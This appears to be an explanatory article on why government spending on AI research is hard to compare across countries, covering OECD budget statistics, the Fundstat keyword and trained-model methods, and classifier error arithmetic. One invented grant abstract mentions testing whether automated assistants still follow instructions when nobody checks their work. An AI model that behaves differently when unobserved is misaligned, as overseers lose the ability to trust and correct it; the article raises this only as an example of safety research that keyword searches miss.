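# Comparing government spending on AI research across countries

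## Government research statistics and why they have no figure for AI

Government spending on AI research is public money for work that develops artificial intelligence or uses it to make new contributions to other sciences. It reaches researchers through research councils, ministries, defence agencies and the general grants that keep universities running. Many countries regularly publish statistics on government research spending and follow common international rules, but the standard tables have no row for AI.

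*Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025), a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), found no standardised, comparable data on public AI investment across countries. Existing figures mix money spent, money budgeted and multi-year political plans. Some cover only research, while others also include military uses of AI. The United Kingdom has several AI totals but no official series. The way statisticians collect and classify data on research spending helps explain the lack of comparable figures.

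### What counts as research

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) sets out the common rules. It is the latest full edition of a handbook that has supplied the standard definitions for more than half a century. It defines research and experimental development (R&D) as systematic creative work to increase knowledge or to devise new applications of it. To count as R&D, an activity must aim at new findings, rest on original ideas, have an uncertain outcome, follow a plan and a budget, and lead to results that other people could reproduce or use.

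Under these tests, software work on new or more efficient algorithms counts as R&D if it rests on new techniques. Building a business application with known methods and existing tools does not count, and customising a product for a particular user usually does not either. A ministry that buys a chatbot for its tax office is therefore not funding R&D, however large the contract. The OECD also leaves out standard testing and benchmarking, but counts the work of devising new or substantially better test methods. These distinctions are hard to apply in practice, and after widespread requests for help the OECD drafted a separate annex, *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025).

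### Budgets and spending

There are two official measures of research money, and they start from opposite ends.

Statisticians calculate government budget allocations for R&D (GBARD) using data from the funder. They go through the government's budget, pick out the items that may pay for research and estimate how much of each is R&D. The result describes what a government plans to fund.

To calculate gross domestic expenditure on R&D, or GERD, statisticians ask the companies, universities, institutes and laboratories that carry out R&D in a country what they spent on it during the year and who paid for it. GERD includes money from all sources, so a reader interested in public funding has to separate out the part that government financed.

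GBARD's rules on what counts also matter for AI. The OECD excludes equity investments, because the government receives an asset in return, so a state fund that buys shares in an AI company adds nothing to the total. Research equipment is included, so a government that buys a supercomputer for its scientists can push up one year's figure sharply and then appear to cut back the next. Tax relief for companies' research is excluded by convention. According to the OECD's *Restoring Public Finances*, direct allocations averaged 0.7% of GDP in member countries in 2022, and tax relief brought the average to 0.9%.

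Even for the same country and year, GBARD and the government-financed part of GERD rarely agree. The OECD gives the example of a university that receives a block grant of 100 units. The government bases 30 of those units on research criteria and the rest on student numbers and teaching costs, but the university may spend the whole sum as it likes. It spends 40 on research one year and 20 another. GBARD may correctly record 30 in both years, while the GERD survey correctly records 40 and then 20. The two also differ in timing, because GBARD assigns a multi-year project to the year or years in which the government budgets for it, while GERD counts the spending when the work is done.

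### Purpose and field

Statisticians divide GBARD by socio-economic objective, the purpose for which the government provides the money. There are 14 objectives, including energy, industrial production and technology, health, agriculture and defence. Two of the 14 are for research with no specific purpose. Both are called "general advancement of knowledge", but one covers research financed from general university funds (the research part of universities' block grants) and the other covers research financed from other sources.

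The funder's main purpose determines where spending is recorded. The OECD gives the example of a project to develop fuel cells that will power military equipment in remote places. The work is engineering and the subject is energy, but the money goes under defence because the defence ministry is paying to meet a defence need. AI research is usually recorded under some other objective too, because AI is a technique that a government may fund in pursuit of nearly any objective on the list.

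University block grants are classified more crudely. By convention, all research they finance is counted under general university funds, whatever its subject, because better data are hard to get. *Government budget allocations for R&D (GBARD)*, from the EU statistical office Eurostat, puts 36.4% of EU governments' 2021 research budgets under general university funds and another 17.3% under general advancement of knowledge from other sources, so more than half of the total had no stated purpose beyond advancing knowledge.

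The other official division, by field of research, looks more promising because it sorts work by content, but the sub-fields that cover computing have no subdivision for AI. The UN Statistics Division's *Fields of Research and Development classification (FORD)* describes 6 broad fields and 42 sub-fields. The code list, reproduced by the Spanish regional government of Extremadura in *Fields of R&D classification*, places "computer and information sciences" under natural sciences. It places information engineering under engineering, in the same sub-field as electrical and electronic engineering.

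### One grant in the official tables

Suppose a national research council awards a university €600,000 over three years to find out how trained neural networks arrive at their answers. (A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numerical settings learned in training rather than from rules a programmer wrote.) Anyone who read the proposal would call this AI research.

The people who compile GBARD may never see the proposal. Parliament votes the council a sum for the year, and the council spends it on fields ranging from physics to history. The compilers cannot tie that sum to a purpose such as health or energy, so they enter it under general advancement of knowledge from sources other than university funds. The OECD recommends dividing this heading further, but only into six broad fields, so the €600,000 is counted under natural sciences, together with chemistry and geology.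 Even that division can be an estimate. In one case described in Eurostat's notes on national data, compilers calculate it with coefficients.

GERD comes a little closer to a figure for AI. The university reports the grant money as it spends it, and the tables count it as government-funded research in higher education. If a country publishes the sub-fields, the grant appears under computer and information sciences, along with work on databases and programming languages. If the same researchers belonged to an electrical engineering department, the university might well report it under engineering.

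Now keep the research much the same and change who pays for it, and why:

| Source and purpose of the money | GBARD objective | Field detail recommended in GBARD |
|---|---|---|
| Research council, open call | General advancement of knowledge, other sources | Natural sciences |
| University block grant | General advancement of knowledge, university funds | Natural sciences |
| Defence ministry, for military systems | Defence | None |
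| Health ministry, to check a diagnostic tool | Health | None |
| Industry ministry, for factory inspection | Industrial production and technology | None |

No combination of rows in the official tables adds up to total spending on AI research. The figure for computer science includes a good deal of work unrelated to AI and leaves out AI work that hospitals and engineering departments report under their own fields.

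The OECD could add a sub-field for AI to its field classification, as it did for biotechnology and nanotechnology in 2006. But biotechnology now has separate entries under engineering and medicine, so anyone who wants a total still has to combine them. An AI sub-field would probably include the neural network grant, but it could miss a cancer study that trains a new image classifier, because a hospital could reasonably report that study as clinical medicine.

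Surveys are also slow. The OECD article *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* points out that a survey's definitions may be obsolete by the time statisticians have designed, vetted and sent it out. Work on AI within the Frascati rules and the national accounts is under way, but Fonteneau and colleagues expect countries to take time to agree on the methods and start using them.

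### What the official figures do show

The official statistics are still a good way to track whether public research budgets as a whole are growing and which purposes are gaining, as the OECD's March 2026 release illustrates.

The OECD (2026) reported that government budget allocations for R&D (GBARD) across its member countries fell by 4.1% after inflation in 2024, a larger drop than it had expected, following a rise of 0.7% in 2023. Funding fell for most purposes. Energy and environment together fell by 8.0%, while defence rose by 1.2% and general university funds by 2.1%. Defence rose much more in the EU (11.5%) and Japan (17.9%). These figures indicate that governments moved research money towards defence. The tables don't show whether AI research gained or lost, because AI could have grown within the defence category, shrunk within the energy category, or both.

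The release also gives totals for GERD, which need more care in a comparison of governments because they include R&D spending from all sectors. Businesses account for 73% of the total across the OECD. Adjusted for purchasing power, China's R&D spending in 2024 had caught up with that of the United States, at about one trillion dollars each. At market exchange rates, it was about half the US figure.

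GBARD figures also arrive late, although GBARD is meant to be the quick measure. Under OECD guidelines, preliminary figures for 2025 should have been ready towards the end of 2024. By March 2026, only nine member countries had submitted official, comparable figures. Among those nine, budgets fell by more than 5% in real terms, and by 7.9% in the United States, but nine countries are too few to say much about the rest. The OECD first announced a more complete assessment for September 2026 and has since moved it to March 2027, fifteen months after the end of 2025.

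The EU publishes its figures sooner. In August 2026, Eurostat's *EU R&D government allocations up by 61% in 10 years* (2026) estimated 2025 allocations at €130.2 billion, or 0.69% of GDP. Early figures are revised, but usually not by enough to change the conclusions. Cyprus Mail's *EU R&D budget reaches €127.9 billion in 2024* (2025), reporting Eurostat's figures from summer 2025, put the 2024 total at €127.9 billion. A year later, the figure was €127.1 billion.

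### Project and institutional funding

Anyone who wants a figure for AI must therefore use records of individual research projects rather than budget tables. How much those records cover depends on how a government distributes its money.

*Modes of public funding of R&D* (Jan van Steen, 2012) sets out the OECD's distinction between project and institutional funding. Project funding goes to a group or a person for research with a limited scope, budget and duration, normally based on a written proposal. A funding body must select the project, often but not necessarily through competition. Institutional funding goes to a university or institute as a whole, which decides what research to do with it.

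If the research council pays for the neural network study, its database will typically hold an abstract and an amount, which a search for "neural network" can find. But if a professor does the same work on a salary from the university's block grant, the funder has no description to search. Large sums are paid this way. Cyprus Mail reported that 35.7% of the EU's 2024 research budgets went to general advancement of knowledge, financed mainly by university block grants. That share is roughly €45 billion.

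Knowing what share of each country's public research money goes to projects would help, because a country that relies on block grants will seem to do less AI research than it does. Official statistics do not reliably provide this share either. Van Steen gathered experimental figures from 18 countries and warned that they were not yet fully comparable. Three years later the OECD decided not to add this breakdown to the GBARD collection, because only a limited number of countries could produce most of the indicators from their budgets. Fundstat, the OECD's attempt to measure public AI research, therefore starts from the grant descriptions that funding agencies keep.

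## How the OECD finds AI research in grant descriptions

Fundstat brings together records of research awards from government funding bodies in many countries, and the OECD analyses the text of those records by computer. *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects* (Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues, 2021) uses AI as the trial subject for this analysis, examining how much money funding agencies give to AI-related projects and which kinds of AI research they fund most often. It counts both projects that develop AI and projects that use it to make new contributions to other fields.

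Until then, analysts had tracked AI research through publications and patents. Paper counts are a fair guide to spending only if a given sum produces roughly the same number of papers everywhere. Otherwise, a country whose researchers publish a lot on small grants would look like a bigger funder than it is. Grant records avoid this problem because they show the grant amounts.

### Building the list of terms

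The OECD searches project abstracts for key terms, so most of the effort went into choosing the terms. *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* describes the procedure in six steps.

The team started by merging two existing lists of AI terms. One came from the Medical Subject Headings, a hierarchy of keywords maintained by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The other came from an influential earlier paper on AI.

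The second step was to turn each term into a word embedding, a list of numbers that represents how writers use a word. The team used a standard program called word2vec, which doesn't need definitions of the words. It processes a large body of text and adjusts the numbers until words that appear in similar contexts have similar numbers. "Backpropagation" and "gradient descent", for example, should end up with similar numbers because people use both in sentences about training neural networks.

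In the third step, the team took articles from journals that their publishers label as AI journals and gave every word in the articles an embedding too. It then compared these words with the base list. Any word "highly mathematically similar" to the words on the list became a candidate for a longer list.

The usual way to compare two embeddings, **a** and **b**, is cosine similarity:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖**a**‖ × ‖**b**‖)

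The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the products. The bottom line multiplies the vectors' lengths, where the length ‖**a**‖ is the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². The result lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real embeddings typically have a few hundred numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose "deep learning" is on the base list with the embedding (4, 3), and the journals also contain "backpropagation" at (3, 4) and "harvest" at (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. For "backpropagation" the top line is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For "harvest" it is 4×4 − 3×3 = 7, so the similarity is 7/25, or 0.28. With a cut-off of 0.8, "backpropagation" would become a candidate and "harvest" would not. A lower cut-off brings in more terms,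 including more that are loosely connected to AI.

Words can also score highly without being much use in a search. "Dataset" and "accuracy" are common in AI papers, but they also appear in ecology and particle physics. The fourth step was therefore to remove terms that were too ambiguous.

The team then repeated the comparison and the pruning on the funders' own project databases, which gave it a chance to pick up terms that are common in grant abstracts but rare in journals. A journal article reports a result to specialists, while a grant abstract explains what the researchers intend to do and why it is worth funding, often to readers from other fields.

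Last, the team divided the list into core and non-core terms. A core term is unambiguous. The OECD gives "machine learning" and "computer vision" as examples. A non-core term has a second meaning outside AI, as "neural network" does in biology. Word2vec cannot separate the two meanings because it produces only one embedding per term.

### Applying the rule to three abstracts

A project counts as AI-related if its abstract contains at least one core term or at least two non-core terms. Writing *c* for the number of core terms and *n* for the number of non-core terms, the condition is *c* ≥ 1 or *n* ≥ 2. Here it is applied to three invented abstracts:

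| Abstract | Core terms | Non-core terms | AI-related? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will use machine learning to predict from sensor readings which bridges need repair." | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| "We will map the neural network that controls swimming in young zebrafish." | 0 | 1 | No |
| "We will test whether automated assistants still follow instructions when nobody is checking their work." | 0 | 0 | No |

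Under the OECD's definition, the bridge project belongs in the total if it makes a new contribution to engineering. The search can't determine whether it does, and would classify an abstract that mentions machine learning in passing, as a routine way to process measurements, the same way.

The zebrafish project shows why the OECD requires two non-core terms. One appearance of "neural network" is weak evidence of AI research, and the rule correctly excludes the project. But the rule would wrongly include it if "pattern recognition" were also a non-core term and the biologists had written in the abstract that the circuit performs pattern recognition.

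Most readers would recognise the third project as AI safety research, but the search leaves it out because the applicants described it in ordinary words. It would have counted if they had written "assistants built with machine learning". Anyone who measures safety research by first collecting all AI projects and then looking for safety work among them would therefore miss this project.

The method labels each grant as either AI or not AI. A project to invent a new learning algorithm gets the same label as a large clinical trial in which one statistician uses machine learning to read the scans. The published outline of the method has no step for splitting a grant between AI and other work. If the whole grant counts, AI spending will include the cost of the trial's nurses and drugs.

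The OECD chose a simple procedure partly so that others could explain and repeat it. A funder that disagrees with a result can find the term responsible in the abstract and argue about whether it belongs on the list. The OECD team can also rerun the procedure when the vocabulary changes.

### Thirteen funding streams

Yamashita and colleagues applied the list to 13 funding streams from eight countries and the European Commission:

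| Country or body | Funding streams |
|---|---|
| Australia | Australian Research Council (ARC) |
| Canada | Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR); Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) |
| France | National Research Agency (ANR) |
| Japan | Agency for Medical Research and Development (AMED); Grants-in-Aid for Scientific Research (KAKEN database) |
| Netherlands | Dutch Research Council (NWO) |
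| Spain | National Plan for Scientific and Technological Research and Innovation (PlanEst) |
| United Kingdom | Research councils; Innovate UK (both through the Gateway to Research database) |
| United States | National Institutes of Health (NIH); National Science Foundation (NSF) |
| European Commission | Programmes in the Community Research and Development Information Service (CORDIS) |

These funders are large, but their figures are not national totals for the eight countries. The gap is clearest for the United States, where the data cover two civilian agencies and no defence agencies. They therefore leave out the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). A report on the study's results by ITIF, a Washington think tank, listed DARPA first among three federal agencies whose research funding had been critical to AI (ITIF, 2021). The study did not include Germany.

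Some funders can't publish their project records or hand them over. The OECD can send these funders its code, which they run on their own computers. They then send back the result, such as the number of funded projects that contain the key terms, without sharing the abstracts. The OECD had already used this arrangement in its microBeRD project, which analyses confidential data that national statistical offices hold on individual businesses.

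Sharing code in this way also makes it easier to compare countries. If agencies in two countries run the same script, their results can't differ because one agency defines AI more broadly. The results can still differ because of the records, since one agency may store full abstracts and another only a couple of sentences. When the abstracts stay with the agency, outsiders can't check what the script picked up.

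### Growth from 2001 to 2019

The study produced two series, and they answer different questions.

| Funders included | First year | Last year | Total growth | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All streams with data for the year | $207 million (2001) | almost $3.6 billion (2019) | 17-fold | about 17% |
| Nine streams with data throughout | $525 million (2008) | $2.2 billion (2018) | 4-fold | about 15% |

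The 17-fold rise is the better known of the two figures, and the OECD acknowledges that it slightly overstates the growth. Some funders' records don't cover the whole period. When a database begins partway through, its AI grants appear that year as new money, even if the agency had funded similar work for a decade. The nine-stream series avoids this by leaving out NSERC, PlanEst, AMED and NWO.

Growth of 17 times over eighteen years and growth of 4 times over ten years work out to similar annual rates. AI funding at these agencies grew quickly on either measure. The headline numbers differ mostly because they cover periods of different lengths, and the changing set of funders accounts for only a small part of the difference.

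Joining the two series would be a mistake. It would show funding rising by more than 60% in a year, from $2.2 billion in 2018 to $3.6 billion in 2019. Some of that increase was real, because EU funding doubled in 2019, but the rest could include money from the four funders missing from the 2018 figure.

The combined funding total fell in 2006 and 2007, when EU funds were cut, and again in 2014, when AI funding at NIH declined. A single large funder can evidently shift the total, so yearly changes in the total may not reflect what governments in general were doing.

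The OECD also compared these sums with business spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $20 billion of R&D expenses in 2018 across all its activities. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics conservatively estimated business R&D on AI at $9 billion, out of more than $160 billion for software R&D. The nine funders' $2.2 billion is about a quarter of that estimate, although the two figures come from unrelated methods and cover different countries.

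### Which agencies paid, and for what

The EU programmes in CORDIS had become the largest single source of AI funding by the end of the period, closely followed by NIH and NSF. *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* attributes more than three-quarters of all the AI funding it found to "these two US agencies".

The three-quarters share is hard to reconcile with other figures from the same study. According to ITIF, NIH and NSF together provided $100 million in 2001 and $1.6 billion in 2019, or about 48% and 44% of the total in those years. To reach three-quarters over the whole period, the two agencies would have needed a much larger share in the years between. A simpler explanation is that the three-quarters was meant to include the EU. If CORDIS was the largest source in 2019, it must have provided more than $0.8 billion, since at least one of the two American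 agencies provided that much. The three sources together would then account for over two-thirds of the 2019 total. The claim about the two US agencies is best left unused until someone checks it against the underlying data.

The ranking changes when AI funding is measured as a share of each agency's total R&D spending. In 2019, NSF, the UK research councils, NWO and Innovate UK had the highest shares, each between 10% and 15%. NIH funds a great deal of AI research because its budget is enormous, but most of that budget goes to other things, so it is not among the leaders by share.

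Both rankings compare agencies, not countries. A high percentage at one agency may mean that the government cares about AI, or only that it funds AI through that agency and medical or agricultural research through others. Because the Dutch Research Council and NIH have such different jobs, comparing their percentages is a poor way to compare the Netherlands and the United States.

To find out what kind of AI research the agencies were buying, the team used a statistical technique called latent Dirichlet allocation. It treats each abstract as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. In symbols, the probability of finding word *w* in document *d* is

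P(*w* | *d*) = Σₖ P(*w* | topic *k*) × P(topic *k* | *d*)

In an abstract about reading X-rays, 60% of the words might come from a topic rich in "image" and "segmentation" and 40% from one rich in "patient" and "diagnosis". The program isn't given a list of topics, but searches for the sets of words that would best account for the abstracts. People then have to decide what each set is about.

The team ran this separately for each agency, compared the results by hand and arrived at 21 topics that could be used across agencies. It grouped them under five themes:

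- general AI techniques, such as machine learning
- AI fields, such as computer vision and natural language processing
- medical applications
- non-medical applications, in areas such as business and the social sciences
- prerequisites and impact, which includes education, training and social impact.

Six of the 13 funding streams funded work on particular AI fields or techniques more often than any other kind. About half leaned towards applications, in medicine or other areas depending on the agency's remit. Two agencies could therefore report the same amount of AI funding even if one paid computer scientists to develop new methods and the other paid hospitals to try existing methods on new problems, because both kinds of work fit the OECD's definition.

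Safety is not one of the five themes. Some safety research may be in the theme that covers social impact and some under general techniques, but it cannot be identified from the themes alone.

### From keywords to trained models

The OECD has since used Fundstat for other subjects, and its methods have moved away from lists of terms. *Measuring governments' R&D funding response to COVID-19* (Aristodemou, Galindo-Rueda and colleagues, 2023) used automatic classification tools to find the relevant projects, then broke down their funding by the research priorities that the World Health Organization had set for COVID-19. It also compared the results with a similar analysis of scientific publications.

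The larger change came in November 2025 with *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* (Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines how much public research money contributes to the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which include health, clean energy and climate action. Key terms are a poor tool for this because a chemist's study of how ions move through a crystal may lead to better batteries even if the abstract never uses the word "energy".

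The team trained a model on researchers' own judgements instead. In a 2021 survey, the OECD had asked scientists which of the goals, if any, their research contributed to. The OECD used the answers to adjust SciBERT, a language model already trained on scientific literature, to estimate from a title and abstract the probability that the work was relevant to each goal or to none.

The model also makes it possible to divide an award. If project *i* received the amount *aᵢ* and the model gives it a probability *pᵢₖ* for goal *k*, the funding for that goal is

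Fₖ = Σᵢ aᵢ × pᵢₖ

If the model assigns a €1 million project 0.7 for health, 0.2 for industry and innovation, and 0.1 for no goal, the OECD adds €700,000 to the health total and €200,000 to the industry and innovation total, and records €100,000 under no goal. These amounts add up to €1 million, so the OECD can sum across goals without counting any money twice. Under a yes-or-no rule, either all or none of the €1 million would count towards health.

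This division is a convention, and a probability of 0.7 doesn't mean that the researchers spend 70% of their budget on health. Still, enough projects serve several purposes to make some kind of division worthwhile. In the OECD's *Government support and policies for sustainable innovation*, which applies the same model, a project's main group of goals receives at most 70% of its funding on average.

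A trained model's accuracy depends on the judgements it learns from. Scientists have an interest in thinking their work is useful, and relatively few of those in the survey said theirs served none of the goals. Paying outsiders to label projects doesn't guarantee reliable judgements either. The OECD report describes a model that the Research Council of Norway built to sort more than 6,500 projects by their environmental effects. Case officers first labelled 559 of them, with two or three officers reading each project. In about 20% of these projects, two officers strongly disagreed about at least one category, and the council had to bring in a third.

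A trained model might recognise the project on automated assistants in the table above as AI research, even though its description contains none of the key terms. The model would need many labelled examples, and the people labelling them would have to agree on whether such research counts as AI research. The OECD's survey asked scientists about societal goals, so its answers can't simply be reused as labels for AI.

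### What Fundstat covers now

The version of Fundstat used for the societal goals contains awards from agencies in 19 OECD countries and from several EU programmes. The analysis runs from 2015 to 2023, when the database covered a fairly stable share of research funding. This avoids much of the problem with the AI series from 2001, to which new funders kept being added.

In 2021, Fundstat covered a weighted average of 58% of the money in official R&D budgets. The share varies a lot between countries, and the OECD warns that this may make estimates for particular goals too high or too low, especially for France and Germany. Some records describe an entire programme, while others describe one component of a project or one agency's contribution to a project that several agencies fund.

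Some idea of the size of the collection comes from its results on energy and the environment. These goals accounted for about 20% of project funding in 2023, or nearly $40 billion, which implies a total of roughly $200 billion. (The report's own summary gives nearly $200 billion for energy and the environment alone. This looks like a slip, since it would make the total about a trillion dollars.)

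The share of research money counted as energy or environmental depends on whether one sorts budgets by purpose or projects by content. In GBARD, the median OECD country put less than 7% of its 2023 research budget under energy or the environment. Fundstat's 20% is not strictly comparable, because it is a share of pooled project money and because the UN goals cover more topics, including responsible consumption and life on land. But GBARD does not count a battery project under energy if a general research council pays for it, while a model that reads the project's abstract can assign part of the money to energy.

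FCCN, the unit that runs Portugal's national research network, has begun adding the country's register of research funding to Fundstat. FCCN says that Fundstat draws on 22 databases. The countries FCCN lists include Germany, Austria, Sweden and Switzerland, none of which was in the 2021 study of AI. The Portuguese register includes projects financed by the EU as well as by Portugal, so the OECD will have to avoid counting the same grant again from the EU's own records.

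The OECD still calls Fundstat experimental and presents it as a complement to official statistics. Fundstat is more detailed than those statistics and, where funders update their records continuously, faster. Government statisticians supervise the work through an expert group on administrative data about research and innovation.

### Whether there are newer figures for AI

The OECD does not appear to have published a Fundstat total for AI for any year after 2019. It has a larger database and better tools than it had in 2021, and it has used them on other subjects.

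The OECD's closest recent work on a single technology is *An overview of national strategies and policies for quantum technologies* (2025), which uses Fundstat to follow public funding for quantum R&D from 2015 to 2023. It charts each year's funding as a share of the nine-year total. More than a third of the money came in 2022 and 2023, compared with 22% if funding had been level. The number of new awards fell in 2023 to about its 2020 level, so funding and project counts can give different impressions of the same year. A similar chart for AI would show whether funding had sped up since 2019, but not how much any country spends.

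The OECD's newer AI estimates use a different method. Fonteneau and colleagues multiply national accounts data and other broad totals by AI intensity coefficients, which are estimates of AI's share of each total. Their results cover public and private investment in EU member states, including skills, data and equipment as well as R&D. They can't be used to extend the Fundstat series beyond 2019, because a change between the two could come from the method, the countries or the kinds of spending included.

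## What grant descriptions miss and how results depend on the classifier

A total built from grant descriptions can be wrong for two unrelated reasons. Some public money for AI research has no grant description to search, and the classifier, the rule or model that decides whether a project counts as AI, can mislabel projects. Adding databases captures more of the spending but doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes, and a better classifier doesn't find the missing spending.

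### Money with no grant description

Grant descriptions miss institutional funding, and the size of this gap varies by country. Rathenau Instituut's *Government support for R&D in the Netherlands* reports that project funding made up 36% of Dutch government R&D money in 2024. The average across EU countries with data was 39%, but the share was 26% in Austria and 51% in Belgium.

Suppose AI made up 10% of all government-funded research in both Austria and Belgium. A perfect search of every project record would find AI grants worth 2.6% of government research money in Austria and 5.1% in Belgium. Belgium would appear to give AI about twice the priority only because it distributes a larger share of its research money through project grants.

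An analyst could avoid this by dividing AI grants by project funding alone, which gives 10% in both countries. But to apply that 10% to the whole research budget, the analyst has to assume that AI is as common in block-funded work as in projects, and block-funded work has no grant descriptions to check that assumption against.

The same effect can distort trends. The Dutch project share was 23.3% in 2005. If AI had been a constant 10% of all Dutch research since then, AI grants would still have risen by about 55% as a share of the research budget. The effect can also distort the mix of subjects. The Dutch health ministry gives out 83% of its research money through projects, while the education ministry, which pays for the universities, gives out about 20% that way. Medical AI is therefore probably easier to find in Dutch records than AI research by computer scientists on the university payroll.

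The 2021 study left out Germany. Research in Germany's *Government funding* puts institutional funding there at almost 40% of the federal R&D budget, or €8.1 billion in 2021, with another €2.8 billion from the federal states. Some of this money appears in project records because the institutions it supports include the DFG, the German research funding organisation, which awards its own grants. Budget categories are therefore only a rough guide to how much funding a search of project records can find.

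### Defence and other missing agencies

Defence research is a bigger gap in some countries than in others. In the United States it is substantial. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* gives the agencies with the largest planned budgets for "core AI", meaning work whose main emphasis is AI, in fiscal year 2025:

| US agency | Planned core AI funding (millions) | In the OECD's 2021 study? |
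|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | $494 | Yes |
| DARPA | $314 | No |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | $309 | Yes |
| Department of Defense, apart from DARPA | $233 | No |
| Department of Energy | $187 | No |
| Department of Agriculture | $104 | No |

NSF and NIH account for 49% of the money in this table, and DARPA and the rest of the defence department for 33%. These are budget requests, so actual spending may have differed. The figures come from a supplement to the president's budget published by NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal research on computing. The fiscal 2026 edition also lists the army and air force research laboratories, the National Security Agency and IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The OECD's 2021 study covered none of them.

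Defence made up only 3.9% of EU government research budgets in 2021, up from 2.3% the year before, according to Eurostat. Leaving it out therefore removes a much smaller share of most European totals than of the American total. The omitted share is growing, though, as EU governments put more of their research money into defence.

### Why a ranking of funders is not a ranking of countries

The OECD's study ranked 13 funding streams, but the headline of Science|Business' *EU, NIH, NSF are the world’s largest public funders of artificial intelligence* (2021) presented the result as a worldwide ranking. The study had no data from Chinese funders and left out Israel and Korea, which had the OECD's highest R&D spending relative to GDP in 2024, at 6.8% and 5.1%.

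Even among the 13, the order depends on how the funders are grouped. The UK research councils appear as one stream, while NIH and NSF appear separately. Combining the two American agencies would almost certainly put the United States ahead of the EU programmes, which led in 2019. EU programme money doesn't belong to any one country, so an analyst ranking France against Japan would have to decide whether an EU grant to a laboratory in Lyon counts as French spending.

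The amounts are also in current prices, converted to US dollars. Some of the 17-fold growth since 2001 is therefore inflation, and a change in the exchange rate can move a funder up or down the ranking even if its budget in local currency has not changed.

### How classification errors change the measured share

Even if every euro of research money had a description, the classifier would still make mistakes. Let *s* be the true share of the money that goes to AI, *r* the fraction of AI money that the classifier finds, and *f* the fraction of all other money that it wrongly counts as AI.

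Out of every €100, €100 × *s* pays for AI, and the classifier finds €100 × *rs* of it. The other €100 × (1 − *s*) pays for something else, and the classifier wrongly adds €100 × *f*(1 − *s*). Adding the two and dividing by €100 gives the measured share, *m*:

m = rs + f(1 − s)

Suppose two countries each spend 10% of their research money on AI. In both, the classifier wrongly counts 2% of the other research money as AI. It finds 80% of the AI money in country A but only 60% in country B, perhaps because B's funders keep shorter abstracts.

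| | AI money found (*rs*) | Other money wrongly added (*f*(1 − *s*)) | Measured share (*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80% × 10% = 8% | 2% × 90% = 1.8% | 9.8% |
| Country B | 60% × 10% = 6% | 2% × 90% = 1.8% | 7.8% |

Country A appears to spend a quarter more on AI than country B, although they spend the same amount. Running the same code in both countries would not prevent this error.

Country A's figure is nearly right only because two errors almost cancel out. The classifier missed a fifth of the AI funding but counted a similar amount of funding unrelated to AI. Almost a fifth of the measured total is therefore not AI funding, so a study that used those projects to examine what kind of AI research the country funds would be partly based on unrelated work.

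An analyst who knows *r* and *f* can work backwards:

s = (m − f) / (r − f)

The true share is (9.8 − 2) / (80 − 2) for country A and (7.8 − 2) / (60 − 2) for country B, which is 10% in both cases. But *r* and *f* are hard to measure. People have to read a random sample of projects from each funder, including projects that the classifier rejected, and the sample has to be large enough to estimate small error rates precisely. If country A's *f* could be anywhere between 1% and 3%, its true share could be between about 8.8% and 11.1%, and errors in *f* matter more for rarer subjects.

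### Following citations instead of words

In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) started with published papers rather than grants and identified the funders from the papers' acknowledgements.

The team merged four large databases of publications, one of them Chinese, and removed duplicates. A program then grouped the papers by who cited whom, producing 126,915 clusters containing 104.9 million papers. A cluster is roughly a line of research, such as hate speech detection or soft robotics. A trained model and, for Chinese text, a keyword search labelled each paper as AI or not. The team counted a cluster as AI if more than half of its papers were. Of the clusters that were still active, 600 qualified, and they contained about a million papers.

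Grouping papers by citation means that a paper that never mentions "machine learning" still counts if it belongs to a cluster of AI papers. But a cluster only qualifies if more than half of its papers are about AI, which tends to exclude applications. If a dermatologist uses an image classifier and mostly cites other dermatologists, the paper may end up in a skin cancer cluster and not be counted. This probably affects NIH more than NSF, because NIH funds medical research.

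The study covered six funders in the United States, Europe, China and Japan:

| Funder | Papers in AI clusters that acknowledge it | Share of its focus clusters forecast to grow very fast |
|---|---|---|
| National Natural Science Foundation of China | 256,526 | 30.7% |
| NSF (US) | 22,984 | 35.0% |
| NIH (US) | 18,821 | 30.0% |
| European Commission | 18,731 | 21.9% |
| Japan Society for the Promotion of Science | 16,139 | 26.7% |
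| European Research Council | 7,037 | 36.2% |

The Chinese foundation appears on eleven times as many papers as NSF, so including a Chinese funder can change a ranking substantially. But the study counts papers, not money, so the foundation didn't necessarily spend eleven times as much. About 83% of the clustered papers name no funder. Rahkovsky and colleagues write that the missing data make direct comparisons between funders impossible, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the Chinese foundation is the largest funder of AI research.

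To solve this, they compared each funder with itself. For every funder, they calculated the share of papers it supported in each AI cluster, took the median, and treated the clusters above the median as the funder's focus. If researchers with NIH grants forget to mention NIH in half of their papers, whatever the subject, NIH's share and its median both halve, so the same clusters remain above the median. The comparison goes wrong only if researchers in some subjects forget more often than those in others.

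On this measure the Chinese foundation leaned towards computer vision, and it was the only one of the six that did not give above-median support to a cluster on bias and fairness in AI. The growth forecasts in the last column deserve less weight. Across all 600 clusters, 26.8% were forecast to grow very fast, so most funders' figures were close to what chance would produce. The team also tested its forecasting method on earlier years, comparing the AI clusters forecast to grow very fast with those that did. Only about 19% of the clusters in either group were in both.

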